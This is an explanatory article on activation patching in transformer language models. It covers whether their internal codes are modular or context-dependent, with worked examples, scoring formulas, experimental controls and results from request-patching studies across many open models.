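# Modular or entangled representations in neural networks: the evidence from activation patching

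## What the dispute is about

Activation patching is an experimental technique for finding out how a neural network arrives at its output. A researcher runs the network on one input, saves some of the numbers it computes, writes them into a second run on a different input, and observes the effect on the output. Researchers have used the technique to locate where a network handles some piece of information. They have also used it to study the harder question of how the network represents that information. The network might have one code for "the question is about a city" that works with any story, or a different code for every setting in which such a question appears.

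In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) gave language models short stories, each with a question about it. Variengien's companion post, *A universal emergent decomposition of retrieval tasks*, gives an example with two prompts. The first has a story about Alice in London and a question about the city. The second has a story about Bob in Paris and a question about the character. Without patching, the model answers "London" and "Bob". The researchers took the model's internal state from a middle layer at the last word of the first prompt and copied it into the same place in the run on the second prompt. The model then answered "Paris", which answers the first prompt's question about the second prompt's story.

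The copied state evidently encoded something like "which city?" but not "London", and it worked in a story other than the one it came from. The same patch in an early layer left the answer at "Bob", while in a late layer it produced "London", because by then the state at that position holds the finished answer.

### Running a patch

Most of these experiments use transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation as a series of additions to a running total. Each token position has its own total, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its result. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An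 attention layer consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one token position to another. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It computes the values of many neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions, and adds a weighted combination of them to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

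Training sets a network's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes an input, and they then stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the numbers that a part of the network computes on a given input, so they change with the input. A component is any named part of the network, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a single neuron.

A patching experiment needs three runs. In the first, the researcher runs the model on the donor prompt and saves the activation of interest. The second is an ordinary run on the recipient prompt, for comparison. The third repeats the second but overwrites the chosen activation with the saved one. Variengien and Winsor write the result as M(x₂ | A ← A(x₁)), the output of model M on recipient x₂ when activation A takes the value it had on donor x₁. Computation before the patch is unchanged, and computation after it uses a mixture of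 donor and recipient activations. In the Bob experiment, the patch changes only the last token position, so later attention heads can still retrieve "Paris" from Bob's story at the earlier positions.

Researchers can patch the whole residual stream at one layer and position, the output of one head, a neuron, or only some directions of an activation (a subspace patch). They often repeat the patch at every layer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for the technique.

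What a patch can show depends on the choice of prompts. One of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples uses "The Louvre is in" as donor and "The Colosseum is in" as recipient. If a patch changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris", the activation carries the landmark or something that the model computed from it. But the two prompts are otherwise identical, so the result doesn't show whether the same code would work in a different sentence. To test that, the donor and recipient must also differ in the rest of their context, and combining the patched information with the recipient's context must give an answer that differs from both prompts' original answers. This is the hybrid answer ("Paris" in the story about Bob), and the transfer rate is the share of patched runs that give it.

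### Modular and entangled codes

Suppose that an activation depends on a variable v, such as the kind of thing the question is about, and on the rest of the context, c. Taking averages over all combinations of the two, one can always write

a(v, c) = m + f(v) + g(c) + h(v, c)

Here m is the overall average, f(v) is the average shift for the value v, g(c) is the average shift for the context c, and h(v, c) is the interaction term. The interaction term is what remains after subtracting the other three, and it depends on the combination of v and c.

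A representation of v is modular if its form and its effect both stay the same when the rest of the context changes. Its form stays the same if changing v from v₁ to v₂ moves the activation by the same vector in every context, at least in the directions that carry the code. Its effect stays the same if later components respond to that movement in the same way. The representation is entangled if either condition fails, and each can fail without the other. For example, a code might look identical in English and French prompts while some later head responds to it only in the English ones.

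The definition applies to a code, not to the whole activation containing it. An activation can have a large interaction term in some directions and a clean code for v in others. A code is also modular over a particular range of contexts, which may be narrow.

Transformers need not be modular in this sense, even though every layer adds its output to the residual stream, because that output can depend on everything the layer reads from the stream. The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that additive updates do not amount to any useful kind of linearity, and that assuming an added change will generalise seems to work only in some cases.

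"Modular" has two other common meanings, and a network can be modular in one of the three senses without being modular in the others. Some researchers call a network modular when its weights fall into clusters, with dense connections inside each cluster and few between them. Others mean that one can remove a part and damage one function while sparing the rest. The usual test for this is ablation, in which the researcher replaces a component's activation with zeros or with its average. Ablation can make a component look less important than it was, because, as Heimersheim and Nanda describe, backup heads partly take over when a researcher disables the main head.

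Neither property implies context-independent codes. A network could have a separate cluster of weights for red squares that could be removed without harming anything else, and still have no code for red that it also uses for circles. Conversely, a perfectly reusable code for red could be spread over every neuron in a layer. Patching can serve as a form of ablation when the researcher only wants to know whether values from another input break a behaviour. When the researcher looks for the hybrid answer, patching mainly tests context-independence, because a code must work in a context other than its own to produce that answer.

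### Overlapping codes and context-specific codes

A second confusion, between entanglement and superposition, is harder to avoid because both are described with words like "distributed" and "tangled". In superposition, a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for them cannot all be at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress features through a narrow layer and then recover them, and found superposition when the features were sparse, meaning rarely active. With three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle.

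Let the three features be colours:

red = (1, 0), green = (−1/2, √3/2), blue = (−1/2, −√3/2)

A network can represent three colours as unit vectors in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, so that the dot product of any two is −0.5. The dot product of a red object's activation with each vector is then 1 for red and −0.5 for the other two colours, so discarding negative values identifies the colour exactly. If three shapes are arranged in the same way in a separate plane, the step from red to green is the same vector for a circle, a square or a triangle. The colour code is therefore modular, even though the colour vectors overlap.

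Overlap causes interference, which can make the reading of one feature depend somewhat on which others are active. If an object could be red and green at once, each reading would fall to 0.5, and with all three colours present the vectors would sum to zero. Sparse features are seldom active together, which is why superposition can be worthwhile.

In the opposite case, each of the nine pairings of a colour with a shape has its own direction, at right angles to the other eight, so the representation needs nine dimensions. The step from red circle to green circle is then at right angles to the step from red square to green square. Adding the first step to the activation for a red square therefore gives a red square plus a green circle minus a red circle, with no green square component.

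*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) discusses a code of this kind, with one neuron for each pair of a colour and a shape. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict a property, would succeed in detecting "red" in this code, since it need only add up the neurons for red things. Yet Olah holds that one should not understand the code as having a "red" feature. The formula above shows how both can be true. If the nine pairings are equally common, colour alone accounts for a quarter of the variation in the activations, and the probe can use this part. Shape alone accounts for another quarter, and the interaction term for the remaining half.

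Olah borrows the example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, who had arranged four codes on a single scale from local to distributed. Olah sorts them by two properties instead:

| | Separate codes for colour and shape | One code per pairing |
|---|---|---|
| No superposition | "Semi-local": one neuron for green, another for square | "Local": one neuron for green squares |
| Superposition | "Semi-distributed": colours overlap with colours, shapes with shapes | "Highly distributed": four neurons cover every coloured shape by their on-off patterns |

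Composition and superposition are distinct properties, but with a fixed number of neurons, more of one means less of the other. Olah roughly estimates that m on-off neurons can represent either m features that combine freely or a number of items exponential in m that never combine. Mixtures of the two are possible when only a few features are active at a time. Researchers still disagreed in 2026 about how much superposition real language models contain.

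People also confuse these terms with a third, "polysemantic". A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is one explanation of it, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. The simplest alternative is a rotation. Suppose two neurons represent two features along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). There are as many dimensions as features and the directions are at right angles, so the features are not in superposition, but each neuron responds to both. Both features' codes can still be fully modular, so the number of polysemantic neurons does not measure how much a network's codes depend on context.

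### The argument over constituents

Cognitive scientists argued over a closely related question in the 1980s, when connectionists proposed to model the mind as a network of simple units. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, replied with an argument from systematicity. A native speaker who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", whereas someone who had learned English from a phrase book might know only one of the two. They argued that this is because both sentences, and both thoughts, have the same parts. This explains the connection only if "John" contributes roughly the same meaning to each, so the parts have to be independent of context.

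Fodor and Pylyshyn applied this to a connectionist proposal to represent "John loves Mary" by a set of features such as John-as-agent and Mary-as-patient. If such features are primitive, John-as-agent has no more in common with John-as-patient than it has with "has a handle", as in the nine-direction code. They objected that keeping all beliefs distinct would require nearly as many primitive features as there are sentences in the language. They accepted that one could build a symbol-processing machine out of a network, but denied that the result would still be connectionist at the level of thought.

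Paul Smolensky rejected the demand that constituents never change. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) has units stand for features much finer than everyday concepts, so that a concept is a pattern over many units and the pattern can vary. In its example, subtracting the pattern for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup of coffee leaves a pattern for coffee as a hot brown liquid in contact with porcelain. Starting from a can of coffee instead leaves a pattern that includes granules. On this view, the two remainders are similar enough to count as the same constituent, though they are not identical. Such variation can also follow a fixed rule, as in the tensor products of Smolensky's *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems* (1987), which combine a code for an item with a code for its role.

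Behaviour alone may not show which kind of code a system has. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) retells an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans, a toy language with ten names and ten predicates, and so a hundred sentences. One speaker might have learned the twenty words and a way of combining them, and another a separate rule for each sentence, but they would behave the same way on those hundred sentences. To tell them apart, Evans suggested introducing a new name in one sentence and testing whether the speaker understands it in others, or examining the speaker's internal states. Examining internal states was hardly practical with people, but it is practical with neural networks, and patching is one way to do it. The question has become more pressing because large language models now do many things that researchers had thought required reusable parts.

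### What depends on the answer

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results concern the distribution of prompts the researcher used and establish nothing about the model's behaviour outside it. Modularity would still be a reason to extrapolate, because what a researcher learns about a modular representation in one setting should hold in others. If the representation is entangled, researchers need to investigate each new setting separately.

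The scale at which one studies a model can affect whether one explains it as modular or entangled. In Pythia-2.8b, Variengien and Winsor found attention heads that retrieve the city from a story only when the city has a particular name, such as Cusco. Someone who had studied stories set in Cusco might conclude that these heads answer questions about cities, and would be wrong about nearly every other story. Yet at the scale of whole layers, the request "which city?" moved easily between prompts in the same model.

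The colour codes show the risk for monitors, which are probes that check a network's activations for some property. Under the nine-direction code, a researcher can fit a probe for red that works perfectly on circles, squares and triangles. But if the network represents a red star with a tenth direction, the probe outputs zero for it. If the network used a separate code for red instead, the same probe would detect the red star.

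A modular code would be most useful for editing, because one could make a correction once and apply it widely. Variengien and Winsor tried this on prompts with a distractor, a piece of text that leads the model to name the wrong city. With one such distractor, Pythia-12b, the larger model they tested, answered correctly 15.5% of the time. Copying the request from a single clean prompt into the others raised this to 97.5%, and they only had to check the model's answer on that one prompt. The method worked much less well for monitoring. Variengien also used it on cases where the distractor happened to name the correct city, to find out whether the model had answered from the story or from the distractor. In most of these cases, it failed to identify the distractor's influence.

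## How to score and read a patched output

To count hybrid answers, a researcher needs a rule that gives the expected output of each patched run. In the story experiments, the rule is to apply the donor's request to the recipient's story. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) generalises this into a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a network. The researcher writes the hypothesis as an algorithm with named variables and matches each variable to a part of the network. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same result as making the matching change in the network.

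Their worked example is a task with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. Suppose the recipient is (triangle, triangle, triangle, square) and the donor is (square, triangle, triangle, triangle). Each has one matching pair, so the answer to each is "false". If the donor's result for the first pair replaces the recipient's, neither pair matches and the algorithm outputs "true". A network that follows this algorithm must therefore switch to "true" when a researcher patches the part that represents whether the first pair matches, even though neither input alone gives that answer.

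Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand so that it passes every test of this kind. Three shapes in four places make 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 combinations of donor and recipient for a patch on one variable, and 531,441 combinations when each variable has its own donor.

### Three measures of transfer

A trained network may pass only some of these tests, so a graded measure is useful. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of patches after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. If the donor and recipient are always the same input, this measure equals the network's ordinary accuracy.

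Interchange intervention accuracy can be much higher than the transfer rate, because it may include donor-recipient pairs for which the algorithm predicts no change. Suppose all 81 inputs in the shapes task are equally common. The first two shapes match in a third of the inputs, so the probability that they match in both a random donor and a random recipient, or in neither, is 1/9 + 4/9 = 5/9. Patching a component that the network never uses would leave every answer unchanged but still score 56%. Researchers should either drop the donor-recipient pairs with no predicted change or report the score without a patch alongside the patched score.

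Geiger and colleagues also use the term "modular features", but for something weaker than a context-independent code. They require that one can intervene on the features separately, meaning that the order of interventions on different features makes no difference and a later intervention on a feature overrides an earlier one. Individual neurons meet this condition, and so do any directions at right angles to each other. Patching is still needed to test whether such a feature has the same meaning in every context.

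Recovered logit difference measures partial effects that leave the top answer unchanged. Logits are the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate the measure with "The Eiffel Tower is in" as donor and "The Colosseum is in" as recipient. The logit difference LD is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", and the recovered share is

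(LD in the patched run − LD in the recipient run) / (LD in the donor run − LD in the recipient run)

A patch with no effect scores 0, and one that fully restores the donor's preference for "Paris" scores 1.

One reason to prefer logits to probabilities is that components add their outputs to the residual stream, so their effects on logits roughly add up. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Probabilities can also hide components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda patched the attention heads of GPT-2 small, an early language model, one at a time on sentences where the model must name the person who receives something. In the unpatched recipient runs, the probability of the donor's answer averaged only 0.03, so a harmful head could not lower it by more than that. One known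 harmful head stood out on logit difference but not on probability.

Logit difference can rise when a patch merely damages the model, which Heimersheim and Nanda call a potential false positive. Suppose "Paris" and "Rome" have logits of 2 and 8 in the recipient run and 8 and 2 in the donor run. A patch that disrupts the model and leaves both at 5 moves the difference from −6 to 0 and scores 0.5, even if the patched activation had nothing to do with Paris. Checking the two logits individually would show that "Rome" lost as much as "Paris" gained, and the probabilities of unrelated tokens might reveal the damage. In a transfer experiment, the usual difference compares only the donor's answer with the recipient's, so the researcher has to compare the hybrid answer's logit with both.

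Variengien and Winsor scored the recipient's, donor's and hybrid answers separately, and they rescaled accuracy between chance and the unpatched baseline:

rescaled accuracy = (accuracy after the patch − chance) / (ordinary accuracy − chance)

Chance here means the accuracy of answering a random request about the recipient's story. The correction matters because donors and recipients were drawn at random, so some pairs could share a request. In those pairs, the hybrid answer is just the recipient's own. With three equally common requests, this would happen in a third of the pairs, and a patch with no effect would appear to transfer a third of the time. The rescaled score falls below 0 if the patched model does worse than chance and exceeds 1 if it does better than the unpatched model, so it is not a proportion.

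One can rescale the probability of the hybrid answer in the same way, with its average in guesses and its average in unpatched runs as the ends of the scale. Variengien and Winsor instead divided probabilities by the average probability of the correct answer in unpatched runs, without subtracting chance. A "normalised" 70% can therefore mean different things even within one paper. They also restricted the analysis to models that answered more than 70% of a task's prompts correctly, since a failed patch is weak evidence about a model's codes if the model can't do the task.

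### Noising and denoising

Many patching studies use a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour being studied, and a corrupted prompt, on which it does not. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of patching. Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the activation it replaces was necessary for the behaviour.

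Noising and denoising can give different results for the same component. Suppose component C is active only if both A and B are. Denoising A alone changes nothing, because B is still corrupted, but noising either one breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of the two, denoising either one restores the behaviour, and noising one has no effect because the other is still intact. Backup heads create this second situation, at least in part. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backups make up for about 70% of a lost contribution.

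A transfer experiment resembles denoising. A hybrid answer shows that the donor's activation, together with the rest of the recipient's run, was sufficient to make the model act on the donor's request. It doesn't show that the model ordinarily relies on this activation alone. Noising, by contrast, can locate a variable without revealing much about the form of its code. Overwriting the activation would ruin a network's answers about colour whether it had one code for red or a separate direction for every coloured shape.

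The choice of corruption can also produce a misleading partial effect. Zhang and Nanda studied sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which should continue with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, a group of heads copies the correct name, and on ordinary prompts these heads direct 0.58 of their attention to it on average. Zhang and Nanda first corrupted the prompt by replacing the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the correct answer. Copying the clean activations of certain earlier heads into this run fully restored the logit difference, with a score of 1.04. When they instead added random noise to the second "John", the copying heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21, and patching in the same clean activations scored only 0.49. From that score alone, a reader might conclude that the earlier heads carry half the information,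 but the noise had probably disturbed the components that use their output.

### Four kinds of answer

Interpreting a patched output requires knowing which request and which story its answer matches. The table gives invented results for 100 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair differ in both request and story, and each combination of request and story has a different answer.

| Patched output | Count | What it suggests | What else might explain it |
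|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid answer | 70 | The activation carries the donor's request in a form that works in the recipient's story | A lucky guess among the answers in that story |
| Recipient's answer | 12 | The activation does not carry the request at this layer | Later components ignore the donor's code in this context, or get the request from another position |
| Donor's answer | 10 | The activation already contains the finished answer | The activation carries parts of the donor's story as well as its request |
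| Something else | 8 | Later layers cannot use the patched state | The model would have made a mistake on this story anyway |

The donor's answer is the easiest to misread. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool for patching and gives an example. Copying a layer-20 state from the word "Tower" in an Eiffel Tower prompt into a Colosseum prompt changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". Lincroft and colleagues give the usual reading, that the activation was causally sufficient to produce the donor's behaviour. But their tool also includes the logit lens, which converts an intermediate state directly into a ranking of next tokens. For the copied state, it ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. The patch may therefore have copied an answer that the donor run had already worked out, in which case the result would tell us nothing about how the model represents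 landmarks. Because both prompts ask for the same kind of thing, the donor's answer and the hybrid answer are the same, so we can't tell from the output whether the patch copied the answer or a representation of the landmark.

If patching does not change the output, the relevant information may be both in the patched activation and in a second place that the patch did not change, as in the case where C needs only one of its two inputs. Lincroft and colleagues also state that an unchanged output means the information was encoded elsewhere, which is too strong.

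In the invented results, 70% of the patches gave the hybrid answer. If each story has three possible requests, the model always answers unpatched prompts correctly, and a guesser would choose evenly among the three answers, the rescaled score is

(0.70 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.55

If ordinary accuracy were 90%, the same 70 hybrid answers would give a score of 0.65. The full counts are more informative than either score. If the model had often guessed among the three answers in the recipient's story, it would have named the third one, which neither prompt asked for, about as often as it hit the hybrid answer by luck. Only 8 outputs are in the "something else" row, so luck probably accounts for at most about 8 of the 70 hybrid answers. The rescaled score of 0.55 looks too low, since it assumes about 15 lucky guesses. Sampling error is at least as large a concern, because with 100 independent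 pairs, the 95% interval for a rate of 70% runs from about 61% to 79%.

### What an average can hide

An average probability of 0.7 for the hybrid answer can come from two different kinds of network. One gives the answer a probability of 1 in seven stories out of ten and 0 in the other three. Its code works perfectly within a limited range of contexts, and perhaps it uses a separate code outside that range. The other gives the answer a probability of 0.7 in every story. Its transfer is incomplete everywhere, which could be due to an interaction term or to other information that was copied along with the request.

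Top-token accuracy separates these cases, because it would be 70% for the first network and 100% for the second. If the networks instead sampled answers from their output probabilities, both would give the hybrid answer 70% of the time, but grouping the results by story would still distinguish them. With ten patches per story, the first network would score ten out of ten on some stories and zero on others. The second would score about seven on most stories, and its chance of scoring zero on any given story would be 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million.

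Sorting results by the donor's context as well as the recipient's can reveal patterns that a single average would hide. If patches into French stories fail regardless of the donor's language, the components that read the request may work differently in French. If patches work only when the donor and recipient are in the same language, the model more likely has a separate code for the request in each language.

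### Where the errors come from

Whether a patch gives the hybrid answer depends on how far the patched activation is from the one the network would have computed if the donor's request had really come with the recipient's story. Let h(r, c) be the activation for request r in context c. It splits into the same four parts as before:

h(r, c) = m + a_r + b_c + g_rc

Here a_r is the part for the request, b_c the part for the context and g_rc the interaction term. Let the donor have request r₁ and context c₁, and the recipient r₂ and c₂. The wanted activation is h(r₁, c₂). A patch of the whole state supplies h(r₁, c₁) instead, and its error is

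h(r₁, c₁) − h(r₁, c₂) = (b_c₁ − b_c₂) + (g₁₁ − g₁₂)

The average and the request part cancel. The first bracket is the effect of moving the donor's context along with its request, and it remains even if the code for the request is perfectly modular.

One can remove the first bracket with the help of a third prompt, which combines the recipient's request with the donor's context. The difference h(r₁, c₁) − h(r₂, c₁) is the step from one request to the other in the donor's context. Adding it to the recipient's activation gives

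h(r₂, c₂) + h(r₁, c₁) − h(r₂, c₁) = m + a_r₁ + b_c₂ + g₂₂ + g₁₁ − g₂₁

Subtracting the wanted activation leaves an error of

g₁₁ − g₂₁ + g₂₂ − g₁₂

The difference patch has zero error exactly when the step between the two requests is the same vector in both contexts. Suppose the donor is a green circle, the recipient is a red square, and the wanted state is a green square. If colours and shapes have separate codes, each made of three unit vectors 120 degrees apart, the difference patch is exact, while the whole-state patch has an error of length √3, all of it due to shape. If each coloured shape instead has its own direction, at right angles to the others, the difference patch has an error of length 2, twice the length of the activation.

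A successful patch doesn't prove that g is zero. Later layers may read only directions of the activation that don't contain the interaction. In the story experiments, for example, the later heads can retrieve the city from earlier positions, so traces of London at the last position may not affect the answer. An error can also be too small to change the top answer. If the hybrid answer leads its nearest rival by 5 logits, it stays on top after an error that reduces that lead by 4. Finally, the terms in the formula can happen to cancel for the requests and contexts tested.

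A failed patch does not prove that g is large. If the patch replaced the whole state, the context part may have caused the failure. Other positions may still contain the recipient's request and override the patch. Later layers may also be far more sensitive to some directions than to others. For small errors, the change in a logit difference is approximately the dot product of the error with a vector of sensitivities, so a short error along that vector can reverse the answer even if a much longer one at right angles to it has almost no effect.

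The activations are worth measuring as well as the outputs. The error of the difference patch equals h(r₁, c₁) − h(r₂, c₁) + h(r₂, c₂) − h(r₁, c₂), so four unpatched runs are enough to compute it. Running the patch then shows whether the later layers respond to this error.

### Tensor products

Superposition might seem to rule out clean swaps, since many features share the same dimensions. The tensor products that Smolensky proposed in the 1980s show that it need not. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, argue that current language models use codes of this kind. Each item, or filler, has a vector f, and each place in a structure, or role, has a vector r. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies every entry of f by every entry of r, which gives a table of numbers written f ⊗ r. The code for a whole sentence is the sum of its tables:

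actor ⊗ subject + see ⊗ verb + chef ⊗ object

Changing the subject from "actor" to "linguist" adds (linguist − actor) ⊗ subject to the representation. This difference doesn't depend on the verb or object, so it is the same in every sentence. The interaction between the subject and the rest of the sentence is therefore zero, and a difference patch is exact.

Multiplying the summed table by a role's unbinding vector recovers the filler in that role. The unbinding vector has a dot product of 1 with that role's vector and 0 with all the others. Such vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, even if they overlap. For example, if the roles are "left object" = (1, 0) and "right object" = (0.6, 0.8), the unbinding vector for the left is (1, −0.75), since its dot product with the right role is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. If the fillers are three colour vectors in a plane, there are six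 pairings of a colour with a place, but the table has only four entries. The pairings are in superposition, but we can still read or replace either object's colour without disturbing the other's.

A patch of the whole table would still replace both objects. To swap only one object, a researcher has to know which directions belong to that object's role, and the methods for learning such subspaces from data have their own problems. The code for red also differs between the two roles, because red ⊗ left and red ⊗ right are different vectors. A fixed rule relates the two vectors, but copying one in place of the other would not work.

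Zhang and McCoy tested the idea by fitting filler vectors, role vectors and a linear map from the summed table to a network's activations. They fitted the final-layer state at the full stop in sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and 5 verbs. The fitted code explained 64% of the variance in OLMo-2-13B, 71% in Qwen3-8B and 74% in GPT-OSS-20B. The remaining 26% to 36% is therefore something other than a sum of independent bindings.

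They then compared real patches with constructed ones. The prompts had the form "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", and the two prompts in each pair differed only in the subject. Zhang and McCoy fitted a code at every layer and used it to compute the difference between the two prompts' activations. Applying this difference took the place of copying an activation from a second run. Across all layers and 14 token positions, the effects of the constructed patches were almost identical to those of the real ones:

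| Model | Correlation with real patches | Mean absolute difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.9998 | 0.00098 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99999 | 0.00052 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.99991 | 0.00135 |

The match is impressive, but it is weaker evidence for modularity than it looks. Donor and recipient had the same context, so c₁ = c₂ and both brackets in the error of a whole-state patch vanish, whatever code the model uses. There was also no hybrid answer distinct from the donor's. The constructed patches do provide some evidence for modularity. They used the same fitted step from "actor" to "linguist" for every verb and object and still had the right effect, which supports a stable code for the subject within one sentence pattern. The averages probably make the method look better than it is, because patches had their main effects at the subject and later at the final token, and the two methods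 had little room to differ at most other positions.

The size of an error in a fitted code is only loosely related to its effect on the network's output. Zhang and McCoy trained small networks to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. In a simple recurrent network trained on reversal, the fitted code explained 83% of the variance, yet the network still reversed every test sequence correctly when they replaced its state with the fitted approximation. They also tested codes on sequences containing pairings of number and position that were left out of the fitting, such as the number 2 in first place. For a more complex recurrent network trained on copying, the fitted code explained 90% of the variance in these sequences, but accuracy fell to 82%.

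### Controls

The choice of prompts already settles some of what a patch can show. In the sentence about John and Mary, exchanging the roles of the two names changes both which name is correct and where it stands. An activation that transfers the answer could stand for "Mary" or for "the second name", as Heimersheim and Nanda explain. Reversing the order to "Mary and John" while keeping the same answer separates the two. Several other comparisons help to rule out explanations that have nothing to do with a reusable code:

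- A random donor, such as a state from an unrelated text, shows how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model. If random donors also raise the logit difference, the rise is no evidence of transfer.
- A same-answer donor tests for a copied answer. Suppose the original donor asks for the city in a story set in London. A second donor could ask for the main character in a story about a man named London. If the recipient's story is about Bob in Paris, an activation that carries the request should give "Paris" with the first donor and "Bob" with the second. An activation that carries the finished answer should give "London" with both.
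- Shuffled tokens keep the donor's words but destroy the question. If the patch still works, the activation may only record that the word "city" occurred.
- The wrong position, with the same donor state written into a different token's place, tests whether the location matters. An effect that appears wherever one puts the state does not support a claim about the last token in particular.

Another useful reference is an ordinary prompt that combines the donor's request with the recipient's story. Running it shows whether the model can produce the hybrid answer at all, and gives the target activations, h(r₁, c₂), to compare the patched activations with.

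## Moving a request or a task between prompts

The experiment with Alice and Bob is one of many that Variengien and Winsor ran. They wrote 15 datasets in six domains and ran the same kind of patch on 18 open models, from a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 to a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Some datasets ask questions about short stories. In others, the model has to supply a surname in the translation of a news article, name a famous person's country, choose a Python variable of the right type, repeat how many pencils of one colour somebody has, or complete a random string from earlier in the prompt.

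Each prompt combines a context with a request, and within a dataset every request has exactly one answer in every context. Any two prompts can therefore be donor and recipient, and the researcher knows the hybrid answer in advance. For each model and dataset, Variengien and Winsor patched 100 random pairs at every layer, always replacing the whole residual stream at the last token. They call it "request-patching" when the patched model confidently gives the hybrid answer.

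### Three ranges of layers

In Pythia-2.8b, which has 32 layers, the answer to a question about a story depended on where they patched:

| Layer of the patch | Patched answer | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before 13 | Recipient's | The request has not yet reached the last token, so later layers still bring in the recipient's own |
| 15 to 16 | Hybrid | The state carries the donor's request but not yet its answer |
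| After 27 | Donor's | The state already contains the finished answer |

All these prompts ended with the same words, "The answer is", so the last few tokens gave no hint of what the question was. The change from the first range to the second was abrupt. Patching at layer 14 produced the hybrid answer no more often than chance, while patching at layer 15 produced it as often as the model normally answers correctly. A model is unlikely to work out a question in a single layer. Variengien and Winsor think that the model mostly works out the question at the question's own tokens, over several layers, and that attention heads then copy the result to the last token. Variengien's post therefore describes the layer as an interface between understanding the request and retrieving the answer, and warns against treating it as the place where either happens.

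The pattern held widely across the 106 combinations of model and dataset that the researchers studied. For each combination, they took the layer at which the hybrid answer was most probable. In 98 of them, that answer's probability was at least 70% of what the model ordinarily gives to a correct answer. According to the post, it was above 90% in 56. How strong this evidence is depends on whether the scores subtract chance, as they do in the post's description but not in the paper's.

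They also report interchange intervention accuracy, which was above 85% in 91 of the 106 combinations. These results are less impressive than they sound because the score averages an early, a middle and a late patch. They chose early and late layers where the model already gave the expected answer with high probability. If those two patches score 100%, a middle patch score of 55% is enough to bring the average to 85%.

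A more informative test used a dataset in which some prompts put the question before the story and others put it after. Patching still transferred the request between the two kinds of prompt, so its representation doesn't depend on the question's position. Variengien and Winsor conclude that the state represents the meaning of the question rather than surface features of the text. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the same wordings appear in both kinds of prompt and the paper reports no control with shuffled tokens.

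Request-patching failed on one task, abstract induction, in the large models. A prompt for this task lists ten pairs of random strings, such as "wFCJI:CCwti", five times over in shuffled order. It ends with the first half of a pair, which is the request, and the model has to supply the second half. Variengien and Winsor suggest that a large model has so many heads that it copies this string to the last token and searches for its partner in the same early layers, several times in parallel. There would then be no layer at which the last token holds the complete request but not yet the answer. If so, the failure is due to timing and is not evidence about how the request is encoded. They did not test this explanation, and it fits Llama 2 70b poorly, because in that model the effect on induction peaked in the same middle layers (39 to 43) as on every other task.

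### Inside the layers

Another finding in the same paper points the other way. Variengien and Winsor asked which heads and MLP layers in Pythia-2.8b produce the answer to a story question. To measure a component's effect, they replaced its direct contribution to the final logits with the contribution it makes when the prompt contains a different question. They left everything else unchanged and recorded how far the correct answer's lead fell. They counted a component as a top contributor if it accounted for more than 3% of the total effect.

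On average, only 18% of the top contributors for one prompt were also top contributors for another. Noise from the random choice of comparison prompts accounts for little of this disagreement, since the overlap was 83% when the measurement was repeated on the same prompt with new comparison prompts. Differences between questions don't fully explain it either. The overlap was 23% among prompts that ask for the city, and 56% among those that ask for the time of day, the most consistent question. Part of the disagreement comes from the heads that retrieve the city only in stories set in Cusco, and from a head in layer 20 that does the same for Valencia.

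To check whether patching pushes the model into an artificial state in which components behave oddly, researchers moved a question about the main character's name into prompts that asked about the season of a story. They compared the results with ordinary prompts that asked for the name after the same stories. With the patched question, the attention heads attended 7% less to the name and contributed 11% less to the answer, while the MLP layers contributed 5% more. The later components therefore processed the patched question much as they would have processed a typed one, although only 57% of the top contributors were the same.

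The heads' attention is also only part of the mechanism. When Variengien and Winsor imposed only the attention patterns from the ordinary prompts, the character's name got a probability of 0.14, compared with 0.69 when they patched the whole state. The MLP layers contributed much less in the attention-only case, perhaps because they still had access to the original question and counteracted the mismatch.

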